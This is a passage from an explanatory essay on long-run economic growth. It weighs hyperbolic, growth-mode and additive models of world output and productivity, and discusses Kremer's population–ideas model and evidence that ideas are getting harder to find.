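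The highest value in 2000 gets the full 250 points, and earlier societies get points relative to it. In *Developing Scales of Development*, Currie (2014) objects that this gives the four components very unequal weight. Energy capture ranges from about 4,000 to 230,000 kilocalories a day, so even the lowest value gets over four points. City size ranges from zero to over 26 million people, so a village of a thousand gets about a hundredth of a point and a city of a million gets fewer than ten. As a result, energy usually makes up 75% or more of the total score. Morris acknowledges the problem and shows that the broad pattern holds if he uses logarithms instead, and mostly holds if he raises or lowers all the scores by 10%.

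Currie also objects that Morris sometimes scored one region's armies by comparing them with the other's. The scores therefore partly assume the result of a comparison between East and West, though this matters less for comparing societies before and after industry. A bigger problem for that second comparison is that Morris used the year 2000 as the standard. Compared with nuclear weapons and the internet, everything before the twentieth century looks tiny, including real differences such as that between a Bronze Age army and Napoleon's. The index is good evidence that modern societies can do vastly more than earlier ones, but poor evidence for when the change began.

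### Gradual over a lifetime, abrupt over ten thousand years

The English figures show how historians can find slow growth where Muehlhauser finds a sudden bend. At Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred rate of 2% a decade, productivity rose by about 13% during the life of a labourer who was born in 1740 and lived to 60. Daily wages in building work fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 because population growth held them down. A grandchild born in 1800 who also lived to 60 would have seen productivity rise by about 34% and, at the average rate for 1740 to 1860, the population grow by about 80%. These are large changes over a lifetime, but they amount to about half a percent a year for productivity and 1% for population, so someone who compared one year with the next would have found no obvious break.

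England's population never rose much above 6 million in the 9,880 years before 1740. Over the next 120 years, it climbed to 20 million.

England's population grew by 10.4% a decade between 1740 and 1860. This wasn't just ordinary exponential growth, because the population can't have been growing that fast for long. At that rate, a population of 20 million in 1860 would have been two people in about AD 230, and Britain had many inhabitants long before then. The growth was also nearly six times as fast as the boom that followed farming in Europe, and unlike that boom, it wasn't followed by a bust.

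Slow diffusion helps explain why such a large change could feel gradual. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, Jason Crawford notes that people built steam engines in the early 1700s but still relied mainly on horses to plough fields and pull carriages in the early 1900s. An invention raises a national average gradually, as individual workshops and farms adopt it. Crawford thinks that growth looks like a series of steps close up and like a smooth curve over thousands of years. The English averages give almost the reverse impression, because they measure how far inventions had spread rather than when someone made them.

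The claim about industry therefore holds up better than the one about farming. Growth sped up by a large factor and, unlike the early farming boom, the faster growth lasted. The gradualists have shown that the speed-up took a century or more and had roots in the 1600s, which rules out a take-off within two decades. But the evidence doesn't fit the stronger continuity thesis, that there was no large and lasting rise in the growth rate even over two or three centuries.

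The Industrial Revolution could have been a large break and still have been predictable from earlier history. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the size of world output with the time it took to double. On this comparison, which the group describes as very crude, the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the existing trend. If that is right, industrial growth continued an acceleration that had begun long before.

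## Whether long-run growth follows one accelerating curve or several periods

If industrial growth continued an older acceleration, one rule might link the size of the world economy to its growth rate, and forecasters could use it. That is the second premise of the argument, and researchers disagree about it. Some fit the last 12,000 years to a single accelerating curve that points to an economic explosion around the middle of this century. Others see a few long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them. A 2026 paper argues that even within a period, productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly falls. For the years before about 1700, studies of the world as a whole have to rely on much the same figures, many of which are little better than guesses.

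### Where the figures for ancient output come from

To estimate gross world product (GWP) for a year in the distant past, economists multiply population by income per person. Many take the population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), in which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones estimate the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Scholars have a few ancient censuses, and they can estimate how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The economist David Roodman, who studied these figures for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes McEvedy and Jones joking that they did not often pull numbers "out of the sky".

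Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%. This range understates the uncertainty because authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. A database built for climate modelling gives a better idea of the uncertainty, with error margins of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

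The income figures rest on even less evidence. The economist Angus Maddison put average world income at $467 a year in AD 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, all in 1990 dollars. Roodman assumed $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, for 10,000 BC and earlier. Income per person therefore rises by about 40% over 11,500 years, while population rises more than a hundredfold, so estimated GWP closely tracks population until about 1500.

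Roodman filled the gaps between Maddison's early dates by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption can be wrong. For example, his series has world income per person falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although the Europeans who survived the Black Death probably became richer.

Brad DeLong used a different method to estimate gross world product back to one million BC. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world income per person was about $1,165 higher for each additional percentage point of population growth. DeLong used this relationship to estimate earlier incomes from population growth. He also added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. This is largely why his pre-1800 incomes of $90 to $200 are so far below Maddison's. Maddison's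 later figures for the first millennium show a slight fall in income, while DeLong's method gives a rise of more than a fifth.

### The equation that reaches infinity

For the growth rate, the equation behind hyperbolic growth is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is output (or population), s is a constant, and B measures how strongly y affects its own growth rate. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles. If B is 0.55, a doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, for example from 2% to 2.9% a year.

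For any B above 0, a little calculus gives the date on which output reaches infinity. Output increases each year by its size times its growth rate, which is s × y^(1+B). It helps to follow y^(−B), a number that shrinks as output grows:

yearly change in y^(−B) = −B × y^(−B−1) × s × y^(1+B) = −B × s

The powers of y cancel, so y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, however large the economy is. It must therefore hit zero, and at that moment output is infinite. Dividing its present value by the yearly fall gives the waiting time. Since s × y^B is the current growth rate, the answer simplifies to:

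years to infinity = 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

The earlier hyperbolic example (100, 120, 150, 200, 300, 600) has a B of 1. Dividing 600 by each number gives 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the next quotient would be zero.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this equation to 2,000 years of world population. They pointed out that exponential growth requires no contact between people, since if two separate populations each grow by 1% a year, so does their total. But people compete for land and copy each other's inventions, so the number of people should affect how fast they multiply. With B close to 1, their curve fitted the record closely and reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose a Friday the 13th as a joke, but the curve did reach infinity around then.

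The date has now passed, with about eight billion people alive. When B is 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the date, which gives about 1.7% a year in 1968, 2.1% in 1980, 10% in 2016 and 100% in 2025. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, which was faster than the curve required. By 1980 at the latest it was slower than the curve required, and it has since fallen to about half its peak.

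The immediate reason population growth slowed was that people had fewer children. The average woman had almost five in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s, even though the world had become much richer. Von Foerster's equation can't produce this slowdown, because in it a larger population always grows faster.

Growth in world output has held up better. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up with rich ones. Roodman prefers to fit the curve to output anyway, because he thinks it is a better indicator of how much a society can innovate.

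### One curve with random shocks

Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is 4 million people at $400 each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Drawing a smooth curve through such points treats every departure from it as a blip with no lasting effect. But an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything that people go on to do with wheels. Roodman therefore added two terms to the equation, written loosely here:

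growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The δ stands for steady losses, such as machines wearing out and people forgetting knowledge. The random shock raises or lowers output and, because growth depends on output, also affects all later growth. Financial analysts use similar mathematics to price options. Given output on one date, the model gives a probability for each possible output on the next. Roodman then looked for the values of s, B, δ and the shock size that made the recorded history most likely.

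His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which puts it eleven standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth. The recorded series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, but individual histories vary widely. In one batch of twenty, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC in one history and is still finite in AD 5000 in others. When the simulations start from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. The model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens, but that figure is meaningful only if the model is exactly right.

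With B at 0.55 and growth at 3% a year, the simple formula puts infinite output 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 60, years away. Reaching it by 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The formula leaves out the shocks and δ, so this comparison is approximate, but the world economy is clearly growing much more slowly than the fitted curve implies.

Roodman reached a similar conclusion with a more careful test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low values would be scattered at random instead of clustered in a fast century and a few slow decades. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more than random variation around a smooth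 curve, though it wasn't wildly improbable, since about one simulated path in twenty matched or exceeded actual output in 1820.

The explosion date depends heavily on the data. Roodman's method gives 2031 using figures only up to 2000, and adding nineteen more years of data moves the date sixteen years later. With DeLong's figures up to 2000, it gives 2022. With guesses that go back to one million BC, it gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the series has a value for every decade or every year after 1950. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a similar curve implies an explosion some time between 1700 and 2000 if it is based on growth between AD 1 and 500, but around 2100 if it is based on growth between 500 and 1000.

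Roodman checked whether mistakes in the ancient figures could explain his result. He first cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later dates, and then raised them by the same factors. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This suggests that errors all in one direction would change the result little, but it is weaker evidence about errors that differ from century to century, or about guesses that demographers made with a theory of population growth already in mind.

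Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could surge or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. He doesn't predict that output will actually become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and the earth receives only so much energy from the sun. In one of his simulations, explosive growth uses up natural resources and the economy collapses.

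### Hunting, farming and industry as growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fits the record with a few exponential curves instead of one hyperbola. Each curve describes what he calls a growth mode, a long period in which output doubles at a roughly constant interval. Each new mode starts as a small part of the old economy and takes over because it grows faster. Hanson revised the estimates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) several times, and the doubling times below are from the May 2000 version. The last column shows how he uses past jumps to make a forecast.

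| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode | Next doubling time if that jump is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson's formula lets each transition be sudden or gradual. In the best fit, the change from hunting to farming is sharp and the change from farming to industry is very slow. Industry, in his sense, doesn't make up most of the economy until 2020. Once that transition was over, growth would approach a pace at which world output doubles every 6.3 years, which is faster than it has ever doubled.

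Hanson's formula has an average error of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. But his formula has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so his should fit more closely even if it doesn't describe history better.

Hanson's forecast of a doubling time in weeks uses three jumps, one of which isn't economic because it compares the growth of human output with the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years. His estimate for the hunting mode is also shaky, since it depends on three population figures: about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC. Roodman noticed that the source of the middle figure multiplies a density by an area incorrectly. The product should be 9.65 million. If that number is right, the population fell by more than half before farming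 began. The mistake could instead be in the density, in which case the correct figure is unknown. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says he believes growth in the hunting era was fairly steady and calculates the doubling time on that basis.

The forecast itself has changed between versions:

- In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* announced the first one and gave the next doubling time as somewhere between one month and four years.
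- The version of May 2000 gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks from the formula Hanson prefers. A plainer formula in the same version, which just adds up four exponential curves, gives anything from about 18 days to four years.
- In the revision of December 2000, each mode again grows about a hundred times faster than the one before. Its abstract says that this "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

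The plainer formula did better in the one test that Hanson reports. Using only data up to 1900, it predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred formula predicts 22-fold growth. Output in his series actually grew 37-fold.

Growth since 2000 has been too slow for Hanson's preferred model, as it has for Roodman's. The farming and industrial parts of Hanson's formula are equal in 2020, so world growth that year should be midway between farming's 0.08% a year and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged about 3.7%, or about 4.4% if new goods added as much as DeLong assumed for the previous two centuries.

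Growth modes have almost the same long-term implication as a hyperbola, though people sometimes treat them as the sober alternative. On Hanson's figures, hunting and farming each lasted for fewer than ten doublings. If the next mode doubled every two weeks and also lasted for about nine doublings, it would be over in four or five months, and the one after it might double every two hours. Roodman points out that such a cascade also ends in a singularity. In practice, there would be less warning in Hanson's picture, because growth can look normal until a few years before the explosion, whereas on a hyperbola it speeds up visibly for decades.

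### Whether the early record supports any trend

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel checked the sources of the early figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little evidence that growth followed a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around it, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend does. As far as he could tell, the population estimates that Michael Kremer used for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Of the several archaeological series Garfinkel examined, the best-founded fitted a hyperbola slightly worse than supporters of the hyperbolic view would expect.

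An error in a single population estimate could remove the trend. McEvedy and Jones's figures imply that population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from AD 1 to 1500, which is an acceleration. But if the world had 255 million people in AD 1 instead of their estimate of 170 million, growth slowed from 0.042% a year before that date to 0.034% after it. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin for AD 1.

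In discussing Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much, but he still thought continuous acceleration more likely than a series of jumps. He considered the period from 10,000 BC to 1500 only about a third of the relevant evidence. After 1500, when the data are better, growth kept speeding up over several centuries, which a few clean exponentials fit very badly. A model with several jumps also needs more adjustable parameters. He suspected that people take such a model seriously mostly because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution. He argued that if ancient population figures are too much like folklore to trust, so is the idea of two revolutions.

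Roodman replied that the question is whether B exceeds 0, because any B above 0 gives a rising growth rate and a singularity. Garfinkel had tested the narrower hypothesis that the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of exactly 1. Kremer did find a value close to 1 for population. Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, which is clearly above 0.

He is right about the mathematics, but the value of B still matters a great deal for forecasts. At 3% growth, output becomes infinite after 33 years if B is 1, after about 60 years if it is 0.55 and after 333 years if it is 0.1. The reply also does not rule out Garfinkel's alternative. If growth was slow until 1700 and then rose once to a new level, output was small while growth was slow and large while growth was fast. A hyperbola fitted to that history would also have a B above 0, even though growth had accelerated only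 once and might never do so again. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing whether growth was already rising before 1700, the period for which the figures are least reliable. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over.

### Productivity that rises by constant steps

World output is hard to measure even for 1900. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity (TFP), mainly in countries with good modern statistics. Economists usually assume that TFP grows exponentially, with each year's gain proportional to the current level. The paper proposes an additive model, in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year.

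If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and about 1% after 60. The paper fits an additive and an exponential model to the years 1947 to 1983 and uses them to predict 1984 to 2019. The additive model's predictions are close, while the exponential model's are far too high. If the additive model is right, yearly gains never slowed, and the productivity slowdown that economists have spent decades trying to explain appears only because a constant gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

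Jones and colleagues then compared the two models' ten-year forecasts using American data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out most of the war years. They made the test harder for their own idea by starting from a 90% presumption in favour of exponential growth. The data up to 1960 did not distinguish between the models, but evidence for the additive model built up after about 1970, and its probability is now close to 100%. The additive model also predicts better for most of the 23 countries they examined from 1950 onwards, and the exponential model's ten-year errors are 30% to 60% larger. Even in South Korea and Taiwan, TFP rose in nearly straight lines through the decades of "miracle growth".

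The yearly gain in productivity has changed at least once. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1890, it rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this change. China had a comparable break around 1980, when its stagnant productivity began to rise quickly.

There must have been earlier breaks too, because if American TFP had always gained 0.02 a year before 1890, it would have been zero in 1840. The annual gains must have been much smaller in earlier centuries. If the additive model holds for all of history, every acceleration came from a break, and the growth rate of productivity fell between breaks. Such a history looks more like Hanson's than Roodman's, but it has no regular pattern for predicting the next break.

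The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because Jones and colleagues mainly compare two models and accept that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards less strongly than an exponential one. World output can also grow exponentially or faster while TFP rises by a constant amount each year, because countries add workers and machines, and poor countries copy the methods of rich ones. Still, these results make it harder to justify extending a hyperbola into the future. The United States is close to the limit of existing technology, so its growth depends more on new ideas than most countries' growth does. If American TFP kept rising by the same amount each year, it would be growing by about 0.7% a year in 2047, the median year for infinite output in Roodman's model.

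### What such poor data can settle

Growth has certainly sped up over the long run. Between 10,000 BC and 2019, Roodman's series grows by an average of 0.09% a year. If the starting figure were ten times too low, the average would be 0.07%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and no plausible error in estimates of ancient populations could explain the difference. So one version of the continuity thesis, in which the world has always grown at about the same percentage rate, is wrong.

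Growth could still have followed a smooth curve to the present. A hyperbola has no sharp breaks, and anyone living on its early part would have seen only gradual change, so evidence of gradual change is not evidence against acceleration. Historians who dislike the word "revolution" might find the hyperbola appealing because it is smooth, but it also implies the most dramatic forecast.

These world data series can't show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500, because a believable correction to a single number reverses the result. More elaborate statistics won't help if they are applied to the same guesses, though better regional archaeology might eventually.

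The figures since 1500 are much better, and they show growth speeding up for several centuries, then levelling off in the second half of the twentieth. Roodman's curve rises too slowly in the nineteenth century and too fast after 1990. Hanson can match the long, gradual rise only by stretching the industrial transition over hundreds of years, and his preferred version then overshoots as well. The additive model fits the recent decades best, but it needs an unexplained break to account for any rise.

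This evidence does not give a usable date for another acceleration. Researchers using different data series and methods have dated the explosion to 2004, 2022, 2026, 2031, 2041, 2047 and 2060, and the first three dates have already passed. The May 2000 version of Hanson's paper gives sample dates from 1963 to 2162 for the arrival of the next growth mode. He acknowledges in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the causes of past changes in the growth rate can be counted on one hand.

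The second premise is therefore true in a weak sense. Growth has risen by large factors in the past, and today's rate of 3% a year has lasted for only a tiny part of human history, so it would be rash to assume that it is permanent. But the record doesn't establish a law under which another rise is due. Evidence that AI will cause one has to come from AI's effects on research and production, not from the shape of the growth curve.

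## Why growth sped up, and why it stopped speeding up

The cause of past accelerations in growth might show whether another is possible. The usual explanation is the ideas feedback loop, in which more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. On this account, growth sped up as long as each step led to the next. It stopped speeding up when richer societies began to have fewer children, so that higher output no longer led to more people.

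### Why the number of people matters

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet code once.

Large populations have an advantage in making discoveries. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery each year, a world of 5 million people gets five discoveries a year and a world of 500 million gets five hundred. People in the larger world are no cleverer and have less land each, but they can all use all five hundred discoveries.

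In Thomas Malthus's theory, new ideas in turn lead to more people. When better farming makes food plentiful, more children survive, and the population grows until the extra people have used up the gain. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, call this the central hypothesis of Malthusian theory. World income figures for ancient times can't confirm it, because many of them assume that people lived at bare subsistence.

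### Kremer's model step by step

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined the two links in a simple model. Output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land, so if the population grows and technology doesn't, each person has less land to work with and income falls. Kremer suggests about a third as a generous estimate of land's share of output. On that figure:

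income per person = A ÷ p^(1/3)

Here A is the level of technology and p is the population. Kremer assumes that the population always adjusts until income per person returns to the fixed level at which births and deaths balance. If A doubles, p has to rise eightfold, because the cube root of 8 is 2. A 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population:

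growth rate of A = g × p

The constant g measures how inventive the average person is. Since the population grows three times as fast as technology:

growth rate of p = 3 × g × p

So a population of 100 million grows twice as fast as one of 50 million. This is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1, the same equation that von Foerster fitted to population without an economic theory. The result doesn't depend on the figure of one-third. Bouscasse and colleagues found that extra workers depressed English wages about twice as strongly as that figure implies. With their estimate, a doubling of technology would support only 2.7 times as many people, but the growth rate would still be proportional to the population.

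One objection is that China and India had huge populations but did not become the richest countries. Kremer replies that ideas cross borders. Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere, so the relevant population is everyone whose ideas reach a place. If poverty makes people less inventive, a sudden baby boom could slow invention by making people poorer. But in the model, the population grows because technology has already improved, so people are no poorer as their numbers rise.

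### Population growth regressed on population

To test the model, Kremer took 37 periods between one million BC and 1990 and compared the population at the start of each with its growth rate over that period. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth per year, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population, there should have been no relationship.

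The fit is much better for recent centuries than for ancient times. The table applies the 0.52-point rule to some of Kremer's own figures.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Yearly growth by the rule | Yearly growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.03% | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
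| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The growth rate in the data for 5000 BC is more than ten times what the rule predicts. This barely affects the 92%, because the gap is only 0.03 percentage points and the regression measures errors in percentage points. Growth was also faster after 1000 BC than after AD 1, even though the population had more than tripled by then.

Kremer found that dropping everything before 200 BC hardly changes the result, and that growth also rises with population in three other population series. He also points out that random errors in the data should work against the model, because underestimating the population in one year makes growth after that year look too fast. These checks are reasonable, but one of the other series has 86.5 million people in 4000 BC, while Kremer's main source has 7 million. The regression fits both series well,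 so it can't be strong evidence about 4000 BC. It is better evidence about the period since about 1500.

Kremer also considered whether technology could have accelerated its own growth without a larger population. To match the historical pattern, each doubling of technology would have had to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

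### Regions cut off by rising seas

Many things rose together over the past 10,000 years, so a regression on world totals can't show that population was the cause. Kremer therefore compared regions that had lost contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If the regions started with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the largest had the most potential inventors and should have had the most advanced technology by 1492.

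| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some Australian tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Tasmanians had once made bone tools and then lost the skill, so a small population may struggle to keep the ideas it has. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

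If size had no effect on technology, the chance of four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and everyone knew their histories before Kremer proposed the test. A larger landmass also has more plant and animal species, not just more people. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that Eurasia had an advantage because more of its species could be domesticated and because crops could spread easily from east to west through similar climates. These advantages would produce much the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

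The model is less accurate in predicting the size of the gaps in population density between regions. When Kremer set the inventiveness constant to reproduce the Old World's density, the model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The fit also required population to affect growth more than six times as strongly as in the regression. Kremer suggests that errors in the starting population explain part of the mismatch, but also that the model may be too simple.

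### Institutions and energy as rival causes

Kremer accepts that laws, governments and markets affect how inventive people are, but treats these differences as fluctuations that average out over thousands of years. They might not average out. If larger societies also developed better schools, courts and ways of sharing knowledge, the regression's estimate of population's effect would include the effects of those changes too. Using only data up to 1960, Kremer finds some evidence of a break around 1800, and thinks people may have become more inventive around that time.

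The loop doesn't explain why Britain industrialised first, either. In 1750 China had about 225 million people and Europe about 140 million, while England had only 6 million. Ideas had been travelling between these regions for centuries, so the loop can at most explain why the whole connected world was improving faster.

Energy is a harder problem for the simple model, because land is its only natural resource. England's switch to coal could have raised growth sharply without any rise in the number of inventors. Supporters of the loop can answer that the coal had always been there, and that people needed ideas, such as the steam pump, to make full use of it. But if ideas were enough, countries without cheap coal should have had an equally good chance of industrialising first. The loop probably contributed to the long acceleration, but nobody has shown that it was the only cause, or even the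 largest in every period.

### How the loop broke

In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts instantly, but in reality it can grow only as fast as births allow. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population has to grow by 0.3% a year to keep income per person where it was, which is easy. When technology improves by 1% a year, population would have to grow by 3%, but world population has never grown faster than about 2.1%. Once technology improves that quickly, people become richer because population growth can't keep up.

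Rising incomes then led people to have fewer children. Kremer lists several explanations, including that higher wages make parents' time spent on childcare more expensive, that better-paid work for women raises this cost further, and that families choose to educate their children for longer. Death rates also fell, so population growth first rose and then dropped. This shift from high to low birth and death rates is called the demographic transition. Kremer's regression predicts that today's population of eight billion should be growing by about 4.2% a year, but it is growing by only about 1%.

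The model with slower population adjustment can reproduce this sequence, from thousands of years of nearly flat income to a sharp rise and then a fall in population growth. It also describes change as continuous. Kremer criticised rival models, which switch from stagnation to growth, for treating the ages of the wheel, the plough and the compass as stagnant.

But the demographic transition doesn't explain why income growth stopped accelerating. In the simplest model, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. World population is about six times what it was in 1875, so technical progress should be about six times as fast.

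### Steady growth at 2% a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, according to Jones. That is a nearly twentyfold rise, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Growth has been less steady in other leading economies, and American growth has slowed since the early 2000s. There is no sign of the growth rate repeatedly doubling.

Economic theory explains acceleration more easily than this steadiness. If a company uses the same blueprints to build a second factory, with the same machines and number of workers as the first, its output should double. If it also has better blueprints, output more than doubles. An economy that keeps reinvesting in people, machines and ideas can therefore grow faster as it gets larger, but it can slow down if new ideas become hard enough to find. Growth stays constant only if these two forces cancel exactly.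 Roodman found that standard growth models almost never produce steady growth unless the economist assumes a steadily growing input.

Jones argues that population is the natural candidate for that input. People, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number, so a constant percentage growth rate needs no special explanation. But Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income growth stayed about the same.

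Jones's answer is that other changes made up the difference. He divides the 2% yearly growth since 1950 roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More people doing research, as a share of the population | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Fewer barriers keeping women and Black Americans out of suitable work | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| More of the population in paid work | 0.2 |

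These figures are rough, and the 0.3 for removing barriers is especially uncertain. Of the five sources, only population growth can continue indefinitely, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and no more than 100% of them can be researchers. Jones therefore expects growth to slow unless something replaces the other sources. His account suggests that the steady 2% is partly a coincidence, which is a reason not to treat it as a law. Roodman thinks the steadiness could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the beginning of a long slowdown.

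### The research equation

Jones summarises how research produces ideas in one equation, which later models of AI research also use:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by productivity.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, because many of them duplicate each other's work.
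- β (beta) measures how much harder each percentage improvement becomes as ideas accumulate.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, as in Kremer's simplest model, a fixed number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If β is 1, they add the same amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If β is above 1, the amount they add each year also shrinks.

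When β is positive, growth can stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. To keep productivity growing by 1% a year, the number of researchers has to grow by about 3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, productivity eventually stops growing too.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The most influential evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They estimated the number of researchers in various fields from R&D spending and compared it with the rate of improvement. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace held from the early 1970s to 2014, but sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

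The same pattern appears in farming and medicine. Yields of major American crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has increased about twentyfold since the 1930s, but productivity has grown no faster. The results for single crops and products also rebut a rival theory that research only seems less productive because the extra researchers are spread over more products.

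Estimates of β vary enormously. The last column below shows how many times more researchers a field needs to maintain the same percentage growth after its productivity doubles, assuming λ is 1.

| Field | β | Researchers needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Whole US economy | about 3 | 8 times as many |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as many |

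Moore's law is the mildest of these cases, although people often cite it as the most striking. Each doubling of chip density required only about 15% more researchers, but the total increase was large because there were more than twenty doublings.

"Harder" here refers to percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. This is a good question about chips, where each researcher adds far more transistors than in 1971, but it has less force for the whole economy. Productivity has risen by roughly the same amount each year since 1947 while the number of researchers has multiplied, so each researcher adds less in both percentage and absolute terms.

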